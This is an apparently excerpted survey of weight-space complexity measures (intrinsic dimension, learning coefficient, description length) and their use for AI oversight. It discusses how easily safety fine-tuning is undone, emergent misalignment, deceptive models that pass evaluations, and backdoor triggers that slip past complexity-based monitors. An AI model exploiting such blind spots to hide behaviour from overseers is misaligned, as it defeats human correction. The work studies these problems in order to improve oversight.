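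Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the same idea to language models, starting from pre-trained weights instead of random ones. For RoBERTa-Large, a model with a few hundred million weights, 207 adjustable numbers were enough to reach 90 per cent of full fine-tuning performance at judging whether two sentences mean the same. A similar task with pairs of questions took 774. The 90 per cent target is less demanding than it sounds. If full fine-tuning gets 85 per cent of answers right, the threshold is 76.5 per cent, and guessing on a yes-or-no question already gets at least half.

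The figure fell during pre-training, and across more than a dozen models it tended to be lower for larger ones. Those models also differed in how they were trained, because Aghajanyan and colleagues could not afford to train a series that differed only in size.

For the puzzle with 1,000 numbers, the two measures nearly agree. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors, ten directions have a curvature of 200 and the other 990 have none, so with α = 1 the effective dimensionality is about 9.95. Nobody has established a similar link for language models. Urdshals and colleagues say that the relation between the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning and the effective dimension of the whole pre-trained model "is unclear". A low intrinsic dimension for fine-tuning means that training needs few dimensions to add one new skill to the pre-trained model, which may already have learned an enormous amount.

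### What recent models add

The RoBERTa results are dated, and researchers now rarely use purely random directions for language models. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) explains that training along them is difficult in larger models. Researchers usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to it. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, the smallest version, rank 1, trains 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

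Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, by rewarding correct answers. Training just 13 adjustable numbers (26 bytes) raised accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95 per cent. When they trained on worked solutions instead of rewards, accuracy reached only 83 per cent with 13 numbers and 84 per cent with 120. On six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder, training 196 numbers gave 87 per cent of the improvement from full training. Larger Qwen models needed fewer numbers than smaller ones to come within 5 per cent of full training, the same trend that Aghajanyan and colleagues saw.

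The 15-point gain probably overstates what the model learned. Morris and colleagues also report a test set-up in which the untrained model already scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, and adjusting 13 numbers raised its score to 91.8. They suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. Qwen may also have seen similar problems in pre-training. Llama models needed about ten times as many adjustable numbers for equivalent results, and all the tasks were mathematical.

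*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) fits this explanation. It measures how long a program has to be to get good performance out of a given model on mathematics, translation and following instructions. Getting strong performance from a model that had only been pre-trained often took a program of megabytes or gigabytes, while less than a kilobyte could be enough after post-training.

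These figures are all upper limits that depend on the method. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) reports that the estimate changes with the tolerance and the training algorithm, and that directions chosen using the data often do better than random ones. The number of weights that change during training is a different quantity. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training by reward alters only about 5 to 30 per cent of a model's weights, which for a model with 7 billion weights is about 350 million at the low end.

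### Cheap correction

The best argument for using dimensionality in oversight is that it affects how easily a model can be corrected. If a behaviour depends on a few directions in weight space, a developer can fix it with a small, inexpensive update without changing the model's other behaviour. On this view, a model with a trillion weights need not be harder to correct than one with a billion, and could be easier.

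*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) provides good evidence for this. Developers who train a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests often find that it gets worse at reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three such models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on examples of refusals. When they updated all the weights, the models became safer but lost accuracy in mathematics, science and coding. Rank-1 LoRA made the models about as safe and kept most or all of their accuracy. In the 14-billion-parameter model, full training changed most layers along roughly 40 to 100 directions each, far more than refusal seems to need.

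The approach did not work as well when the starting model was trained to follow instructions rather than to reason. Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a simplified mathematical model. In it, an update with more directions than the correction needs damages existing abilities roughly in proportion to the number of surplus directions divided by the intrinsic dimension of those abilities. With seven surplus directions, an ability of dimension 700 would suffer about a tenth of the damage that an ability of dimension 70 would. So the correction should be low-dimensional, but it helps if the rest of the AI model is high-dimensional. If they are right, a single dimensionality figure for the whole AI model cannot measure how easy it is to correct.

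Training that adjusts few numbers can still need many examples or rounds of feedback. Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers, but they used 90,000 graded attempts (four at each of 7,500 problems, in each of three passes). A program could grade them because each problem has a known answer. An overseer who wants a model to stop flattering its users has no answer key, so 90,000 judgements would be expensive however few numbers they adjusted.

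### Harmful changes are cheap too

If a small update can make a model refuse dangerous requests, another small update may undo that change. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite several studies in which models lost some of their safety training when developers fine-tuned them to reason, without any harmful intent. A low intrinsic dimension therefore helps whoever is training the model, who is only sometimes the overseer.

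An overseer could respond by protecting the directions that matter for safety, if they were separate from the rest. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) tested for this separation by comparing the main directions of several updates, and found the strongest overlap between a harmful update and a useful one that taught mathematics. Blocking the directions of harmful change would therefore also block useful change. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) finds that LoRA safety updates are nearly perpendicular to the model's own main weight directions. This does not contradict the first result, because it compares an update with the existing model rather than with other updates. A safety update can leave a model's abilities intact and still be easy to reverse.

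Small updates can also do much more than the developer intended. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on examples of insecure code. After low-rank training, 3.4 per cent of the model's answers to questions unrelated to code were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent after full training on the same data.

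Drake and Eberstadt argue that a general shift towards bad behaviour is a shortcut to fitting the examples, and that training with more capacity makes the shortcut unnecessary. The rates are low, the study covers one family of models and some results come from a single training run. Full training is also not always safer, since it produced broad misalignment in more than 20 per cent of answers when the examples were openly harmful medical advice. Still, the insecure-code result is evidence against the assumption that an update in fewer directions has a narrower effect.

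An attempted correction in the same study increased misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt had identified a direction in the model's internal signals that was associated with misaligned answers, and they steered the model away from it while training on the medical examples. The rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent, and the result held across three training runs. Steering in random directions did not raise the rate. With the insecure code, however, similar interventions reduced the problem. The overseer could change the model easily in both cases, but could not have told from that ease whether misaligned answers would become more or less common.

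### Changing a model without understanding it

Reading the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained is easy, but it explains nothing about how the model solves a problem, because each number acts through fixed random matrices on many of the model's weight matrices at once. Morris and colleagues say their results call into question what models learn in this kind of training. To explain the model's behaviour, a researcher still has to study the other 7 billion weights.

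Effective dimensionality looks more promising for understanding, because a researcher could in theory ignore the flat directions. Maddox and colleagues found that moving along them barely changed a network's answers on both old and new data. However, their new data resembled the training data, and an overseer often worries most about rare situations. Suppose a harmful behaviour appears on one input in a million, and on that input the loss has a curvature of 100 in a direction where it is otherwise flat. Averaged over all inputs, the curvature is 0.0001, so with α = 1 the direction adds about 0.0001 to the effective dimensionality. A researcher relying on the measure would therefore ignore this direction, although it might be the one the overseer most needs to find.

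## The case for the learning coefficient

The learning coefficient, written λ, measures how much room there is around a trained network's weights for other weights that do almost as well. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. A model is singular if many settings of its weights give the same function. The toy network whose weights a and b must multiply to 6 is singular, and larger neural networks are singular to a much greater extent.

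Curvature is a poor measure of how much a model's parameters can vary without raising the loss much, because it is zero both along a flat direction and along one where the loss rises only further out. Watanabe's theory instead measures the volume of parameters whose loss is close to the minimum.

### From curvature to volume

Suppose we accept any weights near the trained ones whose loss is at most ε higher. These weights fill a region with volume V(ε), which shrinks as we lower the tolerance ε. Watanabe showed that for small ε the volume follows a law:

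V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out, and dividing the tolerance by 16 divides the volume by 16^λ, which is 16 if λ is 1 but only 2 if λ is 1/4.

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) applied the law to the neighbourhood of a single trained network, which gives the local learning coefficient (LLC). They also explain it in bits, since picking out a smaller region takes more bits. Once the tolerance ε is small, each halving of it adds about λ bits.

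The table shows this calculation for four losses with two weights each. The number of bits is λ · log₂(1/ε), which is 8λ at this tolerance. This omits the constant c, which would change each figure by less than one bit if the weights lie between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Region within the tolerance | Curvatures at the origin | λ | Bits at ε = 2⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc of radius √ε | 2 and 2 | 1 | 8 |
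| w₁² | A strip of half-width √ε | 2 and 0 | 1/2 | 4 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | A rounded square of half-width ε^(1/4) | 0 and 0 | 1/2 | 4 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | A cross along both axes | 0 and 0 | 1/4 | 2 |

At this tolerance the disc has a radius of 1/16. The strip is just as narrow, but w₂ can take any value. In the last row the loss is zero along both axes, and one arm of the cross has a half-width of about 1/4 because the loss rises slowly there. That arm holds most of the volume, so it determines λ.

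The last two losses have the same Hessian at the origin, with every entry zero, so their effective dimensionality is zero for any α, even though one λ is twice the other. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, use a similar comparison to argue that curvature is "a poor judge of volume". They grant that the number of curved directions gives a lower bound on complexity. λ is at most d/2, half the number of weights, and reaches this value when the loss curves upwards in every direction, as in the first row. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, summarizes the theory as the claim that a simpler solution is one with a smaller λ rather than one with fewer parameters.

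The learning coefficient also avoids a weakness of effective dimensionality, which gave the toy network different values at a = 2, b = 3 and at a = 1, b = 6. The LLC is 1/2 at both settings, because the acceptable weights around each form a thin strip along a curve. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged. The multiplicity matters where such curves cross. If the network had to multiply by 0 to fit the data, the solutions would be the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, and at their crossing λ would still be 1/2 but m would be 2.

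### Trading accuracy for simplicity

The theory's main prediction concerns Bayesian learning, in which a learner spreads probability over all settings of the weights and shifts it as data arrive. A region of weight space gains probability if its weights fit the data well, and also if it contains many good weights. After n examples, the score of a region around a solution with average loss L is approximately

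free energy ≈ n · L + λ · log n

and the learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. The first term grows faster than the second, so simplicity matters most when data are scarce.

For example, take a simple solution with λ = 10 and a complex one with λ = 30 whose loss is lower by 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution's worse fit adds a penalty of 100, while the complex one's extra complexity adds 20 × log 10,000, or about 184, so learning favors the simple solution. With 50,000 examples, the penalties are 500 and about 216, so learning favors the complex one. The switch happens at around 20,000 examples and can be abrupt.

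*Math for AI safety* notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not directly cover the small, noisy steps developers use to train networks. Some evidence suggests that ordinary training behaves similarly. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on small transformers (the design behind today's language models) in which training first approached a general solution with a low estimated LLC and then moved to a memorised one with a higher LLC. The formula also holds only as n, the amount of data, goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a comment on an online forum, warns that with finite data the formula's errors could be very large in networks with many weights.

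### Estimating it in a real network

Nobody can calculate the volume around billions of weights directly. Lau and colleagues devised a program that lets the weights wander near their trained values and records how much the loss rises. At each step the program does three things:

1. It works out the slope of the loss on a small batch of data and moves the weights slightly downhill.
2. It adds random noise to them.
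3. It pulls them back a little towards their trained values.

The estimate is nβ × (average loss as the weights wander − loss at the trained weights). nβ controls how strongly the loss confines the wandering, and γ controls how strongly the weights are pulled back toward their trained values. If the weights can move far without adding much loss, the estimate is low.

These settings affect the estimate of the LLC but not its true value. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the pull must be weak enough for the weights to move through the whole valley and strong enough to keep them out of the next one. If the weights reach a much lower loss elsewhere, the estimate can turn negative, which makes no sense as a measure of complexity. In theory, β should be set to 1/log n, but Urdshals and colleagues found that this was too small for stable estimates on language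 models.

In a simple bowl-shaped valley, a direction with curvature h adds ½ · h/(h + γ/nβ) to the estimate, which is half of the effective-dimensionality formula with γ/nβ in place of α. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 and nβ = 30, which corresponds to α = 10. With those settings, the toy network would score about 0.36 at one pair of weights and 0.44 at the other, instead of 0.5 at both. The practical estimate therefore brings back some of the dependence on parameterisation that the definition removes.

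Their estimates for language models with millions to billions of weights were in the hundreds, which they call unrealistic and list among the method's problems. The estimates are also doubtful because, by the formula above, an estimate of 100 with nβ = 30 means that the average loss while wandering was 3.3 higher than at the start. The program was therefore sampling much worse networks rather than nearly-as-good ones. For this reason among others, the safest comparisons are between stages in the training of one model, using the same settings throughout. An overseer comparing two developers' models would lack this common basis. A single estimate for a model with 6.9 billion weights also took about three and a half hours on one high-end processor.

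Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, say they trust the ordering of their estimates but can't guarantee the values. Few exact values are known to check them against. Mathematicians have exact values for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps. For ordinary three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds and reports that an earlier bound was sometimes far from the known value. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the sampling problem by estimating the local volume itself rather than its exponent, which takes fewer samples and needs no artificial pull.

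### What compression adds

If many settings close to a network's weights work almost as well, an engineer should be able to store the weights less precisely without hurting performance much. Urdshals and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea and tested it on language models.

The theorem concerns two people who share a network's design but not its weights. The sender wants to transmit n examples. She first names a particular network and then sends the examples in a code based on that network's predictions. Networks whose functions fill more of weight space get shorter names. A precise name costs more bits, while a vague one makes the second part of the message longer, and the best compromise is a tolerance of about 1/n. The message is then longer than one based on the true distribution of the data by

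λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a term that stays bounded

With a million examples, log₂ n is about 20. A network with 1,000 weights and no redundancy has λ = 500, so the main term is about 10,000 bits. If λ is 100, the main term is about 2,000 bits. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe theoretical weakness for language, although they think it is reasonable for pre-training on separate chunks of text.

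They use a less formal argument to connect this to quantization, the common practice of rounding each weight to one of a limited number of levels, and predict that the bits needed per weight grow in proportion to the LLC. They tested this on Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, saved at different stages of training. For each one, they found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. This tolerance is quite generous. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.5 cuts the typical probability given to the correct next token by about 39 per cent.

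Models with higher LLCs needed more levels. Over selected stages of training, a straight line accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation within each model (R² ≥ 0.98). (The paper describes the straight line in one place as a relation with the number of bits and in another as a relation with the number of levels. The theory predicts the first.)

The fit is less impressive than it sounds. It leaves out some stages of training, including everything after step 90,000, where the original training seems to have become unstable. More importantly, both the LLC and the number of levels rise during training, and plotting the levels against training time gives similar curves, so the experiment can't rule out that each simply follows the amount of training. Comparing models trained for the same length of time but in different ways would be more convincing. Other kinds of compression gave weaker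 results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of thinner ones, the relationship held for most models but flattened out late in the training of the largest. When they removed attention heads at random, the results were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

Even a perfect correlation would only show that the LLC measures how precisely someone has to store a model. An overseer reviews what the model does, and the same model stored in fewer bits may be no easier to check.

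### The argument from safety

Hoogland and van Wingerden give two reasons why the LLC could matter for safety. The first is that it could be used to distinguish models that behave alike on tests. They ask whether an overseer could tell a model that is deceiving its developers from one that isn't when both pass the same evaluations. Comparing their weights directly doesn't work, because the models are singular. Comparing their answers would take an astronomical number of inputs, including some that the overseer would rather not try. But if a quantity stays the same whenever two models are essentially the same, a difference in it proves that the models differ.

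Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues develop this into a theory of how alignment (getting an AI system to try to do what people want) could fail. Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere, and developers influence which one they get mainly by choosing the data. Human values are full of exceptions and fine distinctions, so the intended solution may have a high λ, while a shortcut that satisfies most of the training examples has a low one. By the free-energy formula, a learner could settle on the misaligned shortcut even though the intended solution has the lowest loss. With enough data, it would settle on the intended solution instead, but the developer may never have that much.

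Their evidence that this happens with alignment is indirect. They present the formula as a proof of concept, and the experiment they cite concerns linear regression, not values. They take seriously the view that practical methods may continue to be enough, as they have been so far. In reply, they point to steam engines, which engineers built by trial and error until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary. Hoogland (2025) draws the same parallel in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. *Patterning* (2026) takes up the constructive side of this programme, in which developers would choose data to produce a particular internal structure, and uses the LLC as one of its targets.

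The second reason is that the LLC could reveal sudden changes during training. Hoogland and van Wingerden think most of the risk comes from unexpected shifts in a model's values or abilities, and they hope to detect these as jumps in the LLC. Such jumps occur in simple networks. In deep linear networks, for instance, the LLC rises suddenly when the loss drops suddenly. Detecting shifts this way would help an overseer decide when to stop training and run more tests.

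### Would it help an overseer?

The best evidence for the first claim only partly supports it. Lau and colleagues trained an image-recognition network, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. Most of the runs ended with a training loss near zero, yet their LLCs differed, and the runs with lower LLCs did better on new images. The LLC therefore distinguished networks that looked alike in training, but an ordinary test of accuracy would have done so too. The experiment didn't include the difficult case for an overseer, which is a pair of models that both pass every available test.

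Equal LLCs also don't prove that two models behave alike, as Hoogland and van Wingerden acknowledge. A toy network that multiplies by 6 and one that multiplies by −6 both have λ = 1/2, although their outputs always have opposite values. If two models have different LLCs, the overseer still doesn't know which one to worry about. People who say that complexity makes AI systems hard to control would expect trouble from the model with the higher value, but in the scenario that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe, the misaligned solution has the lower value.

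The LLC has so far worked better as an alarm in small networks than in large ones. In the Pythia experiments, it rose smoothly through training in all but the smallest models (up to 70 million weights). Hoogland and van Wingerden had predicted that sudden changes in larger models would be common but "hidden", perhaps because many small ones overlap. The measurements also started only at step 2,000, so they would have missed any earlier changes. Still, an overseer watching this curve for a billion-parameter model would have seen no jump to investigate. Even when the curve does jump, it doesn't show what has changed in the network.

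Rare behaviour is a harder problem because it can add to λ in theory while barely changing the estimate. In the earlier example, a harmful behaviour appears on one input in a million and gives an otherwise flat direction an average curvature of 0.0001. In theory this direction adds 1/2 to λ, because the exponent depends on the form of the rise in loss, not its steepness. This is an advantage over effective dimensionality. But the law holds only when the tolerance is small enough for such a slight rise to matter. At the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used, the direction would add about 0.000005 to the estimate, far too little to notice among values in the hundreds.

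An overseer could get round this by changing the data. If the triggering input made up one example in ten, the average curvature would be 10 and the same direction would add 0.25. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of refinement on small two-layer language models. Two attention heads specialised in continuing sequences that had appeared earlier in the text. At the end of training, their estimated learning coefficients were nearly identical on general text, but one head scored clearly higher on computer code. The researchers then switched off each head in turn and confirmed that this one mattered more for punctuation and other structural patterns.

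So the LLC can reveal a specialised component that does not show up on average data, if someone supplies the right data. The researchers knew to try code because it is full of repeated patterns. An overseer looking for an unknown trigger has no such clue, and an overseer who already had examples of the trigger could more simply test the model on them.

The same study contains the closest thing to evidence about oversight, which concerns how easily a model's components can be understood. Wang and colleagues also estimated the LLC of each head separately by varying only that head's weights. In the second layer, heads with low values tended to follow simple rules, such as matching brackets, while heads with high values had memorised many common sequences of three or four tokens. A researcher can describe a bracket-matching rule in one sentence, but describing a head full of memorised sequences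 takes a long list. If this pattern held in large models, the LLC could tell researchers which components would take longest to explain. However, these models had only two layers of attention heads and none of the other components that usually sit between them. The researchers also used data from the whole course of training to tell the types of head apart, which an overseer who receives only the finished model wouldn't have.

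None of these studies measured whether people make more errors when they oversee a network with a higher LLC, or need more effort to correct it. The theory also doesn't yet cover the stage of training that matters most for many overseers. Urdshals and colleagues say their framework hasn't explained the abilities that models gain in post-training, when developers also teach models to refuse dangerous requests and to work as agents.

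### Skalse's objection

A more basic objection is that a low λ needn't mean simple behaviour. Joar Skalse made it in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), a post mainly about why neural networks generalise, or do well on data they haven't seen. A network with far more weights than examples could fit its data in many ways, most of which would fail on new data, but training usually finds one that works. Supporters of the theory had suggested that this is because learning favours a low λ, a low λ means a simple function, and simple functions generalise.

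Skalse accepts the first step but rejects the second. His counterexample is a model with 15 weights that fits polynomials up to the fourth degree. He arranged the weights so that a more complicated polynomial had more redundant settings, and therefore a lower λ, than the simple one most people would choose. The model satisfies the theory's assumptions but would tend to learn the wrong function.

An even smaller case shows how this can happen. One network multiplies its input by w and another by w³, so both can multiply by any number. If the correct multiplier is 0, the loss is proportional to w² in the first network and w⁶ in the second. Both then compute the same function, but λ is 1/2 in one and 1/6 in the other. (Lau and colleagues' invariance result doesn't apply, because taking a cube root isn't smooth at zero.) Skalse concludes that the real explanation lies in how weights map to functions,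 and that the theory explains little about this mapping.

Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory at the University of Melbourne, largely agreed with him about generalisation. Murfet replied that he thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with too many weights can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. He also accepted that some expository writing had given readers the wrong impression. Yet the summary of Hoogland's 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, still says that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize".

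Other replies defended the LLC as a measure of real networks. Liam Carroll, who had written an introduction to the theory, called the polynomial example pathological and expected simpler functions to have lower λ in practice. Another commenter argued that the example has the same redundancies everywhere, whereas a neural network gains extra ones when it computes something simple. For example, if two neighbouring pieces of a function line up, the network can move the boundary between them without changing any output. Skalse agreed that his example was artificial and that a low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks, but said this correlation is an additional assumption that doesn't follow from the theorems. He also agreed with Murfet that the theory could be useful for studying sudden changes in training.

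The most useful part of the exchange for an overseer is Murfet's account of what λ measures, which is how hard it is to refine an almost correct setting of the weights within a given network design. The same behaviour can be easy to refine in one design and hard in another. To know how long a description of the behaviour itself would have to be, an overseer needs a measure that doesn't depend on how a network's weights produce that behaviour.

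## The case for description length

Description length can measure the complexity of a system's behaviour. If evaluators count the bits needed to specify that behaviour, two networks that compute the same function get the same figure, however different their weights are.

The argument for using description length in oversight starts from the common view that understanding a system means having an account of it that is much shorter than a record of everything it does. For example, someone who knows that a program multiplies by 6 doesn't need to memorise its outputs. An account that specifies what the system does in every case is itself a description of the system, so it can't be shorter than the shortest description. That length is therefore the minimum an overseer has to take in.

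Even the shortest account of a system can take a long time to read. By a common estimate, English text carries about one bit per character, so a person who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 1,500 bits a minute. At that rate, a million-bit account takes 11 hours to read, and a billion-bit account takes more than five working years.

### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity gives "shortest description" an exact meaning. The complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that outputs x. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. The shortest program that prints the results of a million coin flips is almost certainly about as long as the list of results.

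The choice of language matters only up to a constant. If someone has a program in language B, they can run it in language A by first adding an interpreter, which is a program in A that carries out instructions written in B. So

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on x. For very long strings c hardly matters. For short ones it can decide the result, since an interpreter of 100,000 bits is longer than many of the descriptions an overseer might want to compare.

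A more serious problem is that no program can calculate K for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A programmer could add a few lines that go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. The extended program would be only slightly longer than 10,000 bits, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist. Researchers can still find upper limits on K, because every compressed file is a description of its contents, but they usually can't show that no shorter description exists.

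High complexity also doesn't always mean that there is much to understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, points out that a random string has nearly the highest possible complexity, although "it's random" covers everything important about it. A related measure, sophistication, counts only a string's structure. It is the length of the shortest program that picks out a set of strings in which the given string looks like a random member.

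### A rule and its exceptions

An overseer may accept an account that gets some cases wrong. The principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, charges for those cases as well. In its simplest form, it uses a two-part code:

total length = length of the rule + length of the data, given the rule

Suppose an overseer has a list of 1,000 requests, of which a chatbot refused 100. Recording each decision separately takes 1,000 bits. Stating the refusal rate and using a code suited to it takes about 480. A rule such as "refuse any request that mentions explosives" might take 60 bits to state. If the rule gets five requests wrong, recording how many exceptions there are and which ones takes about 53 more bits, for a total of about 113. Adding a 20-bit clause to the rule for each exception instead would bring the total to 160.

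The principle therefore favours the simple rule with five exceptions. However, the code uses the same number of bits for every exception of this kind, and one of the five may be the answer that worries the overseer most. The theorem that connects the learning coefficient to compression also uses a two-part code.

### Weights, function and explanation

People who call a model "compressible" may mean any of three lengths. The first is the length of the weights. A model with 7 billion weights stored at 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits, and rounding the weights may reduce this. The second is the length of the shortest program with the same outputs, which may be far smaller. The toy network that stores a = 2 and b = 3 computes the same function as the instruction "multiply by 6". The third is the length of the explanation an overseer needs, which must use familiar terms and let a person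 work out an answer in reasonable time. This explanation may be longer than the shortest program, just as a readable text is longer than its zip file.

These lengths can differ enormously for one system. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, without any training set. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle reproduce all its weights. But anyone using that program would have to repeat the training, and they would learn nothing from the program about why AlphaZero prefers one move to another. A similar program for a language model would also have to contain the training text.

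A network's weights can also be short when no short explanation of the network is available. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. One network with 432 weights finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. At 32 bits each, its weights take up less than 14,000 bits, about ten minutes' reading at the rate above. ARC's researchers worked out what five of its 16 internal units do. For example, one unit approximately tracks the largest number seen up to the step before last. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC does not consider the network fully understood. The largest network in the collection that ARC "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 weights. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described models with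 dozens to hundreds of weights as remarkably hard to interpret completely.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

The most direct test of the link between length and understanding is *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), in which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has about 8,300 weights and one attention head. On average, the models answer correctly on 99.92 per cent of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists.

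The researchers examined one model, then checked the others, and found that the models use a simple method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next number down, then copies what it attends to. If the list contains 40 and 39, 40 gets most of the attention and becomes the answer.

The researchers then asked how much this knowledge helps in proving that a model is accurate. Each of their 102 proof strategies consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that the true accuracy can't be lower. They measured a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs. They also estimated how many free numbers would still be needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. They call this the unexplained dimensionality.

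| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

Trying every list requires no understanding of the model, and it leaves 2³⁰ dimensions unexplained because each list has a separate score for each of 64 possible answers. The cubic proof, whose work grows with the cube of the range of numbers, uses the fact that a model of this design must be right about a list if it is right about certain simpler ones. For the list 5, 20, 60, 10, the simpler lists keep 60 as the largest number and 10 as the last, and contain at most one other value, such as 5, 5, 60, 10. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than trying every list, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower.

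The sub-cubic proofs are another 16 times shorter. They replace parts of the model with simple approximations and use a worst-case bound for the remaining error. Understanding the model makes a large difference to the guarantee. One technique relies on the fact that some components barely vary with one of their inputs, and without it the guarantee falls from 70 to 35 per cent at about the same proof length. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee also tended to be higher for models that matched the researchers' explanation more closely.

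The main obstacle was error with no apparent structure. A model's attention pattern is the product of several tables of weights. The researchers could replace the whole product with its strongest pattern and lose little. When they simplified each table separately, the errors were again small, but they had no short argument for why the errors wouldn't build up, so they had to allow for the worst combination. That was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Similarly, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10, but someone who can't prove anything about the signs must allow for 100.

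The shorter proofs did depend on understanding, in very small models with a very simple task. But Gross and colleagues measured the length of a computation. Their shortest proofs take about two million operations, more than anyone would read, while the explanation behind them fits in a sentence. An overseer who has only that explanation still doesn't know how often the model fails.

### Later proofs

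The same method can expose a gap in an explanation that looked complete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently. Wu and colleagues tried to turn one of these explanations into a proof of the networks' accuracy, but the resulting proof guaranteed only 0 per cent for each of the 100 networks they trained. Proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. For roughly half of the networks, they guaranteed nothing. Many of these networks departed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify. But they warn that a poor guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because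 the translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained a part of a network that earlier researchers had described only by trying every input. The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that a layer of 512 ReLU units approximates the area under a curve, with each unit supplying one thin rectangle. This let them compute an upper bound on the layer's error in time proportional to its number of weights. They counted any bound below 100 per cent relative error as a success, which is a lenient standard.

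*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends proofs of this kind as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism, whatever method produced it. However, researchers have had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work with a crosscoder, a program that rewrites the internal signals of many layers as combinations of a shared set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. So far this works only in principle. For a language model with 33 million weights, the method gives a meaningful limit on the error within some individual layers but not for the whole model.

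Much of the error comes from features that act on the same unit at once, so a list of features, however short, is not a full explanation. The researchers retrained the crosscoder to reduce this overlap. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit then preserved 63 per cent of the full set's performance, compared with 10 per cent before retraining. They also examined a model with a planted trigger phrase that makes it print a hostile message. Features interacted unusually strongly at the trigger, although the crosscoder had never seen it in training. That might help an overseer find hidden behaviour, but in this test the researchers already knew where to look.

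### Scoring explanations in bits

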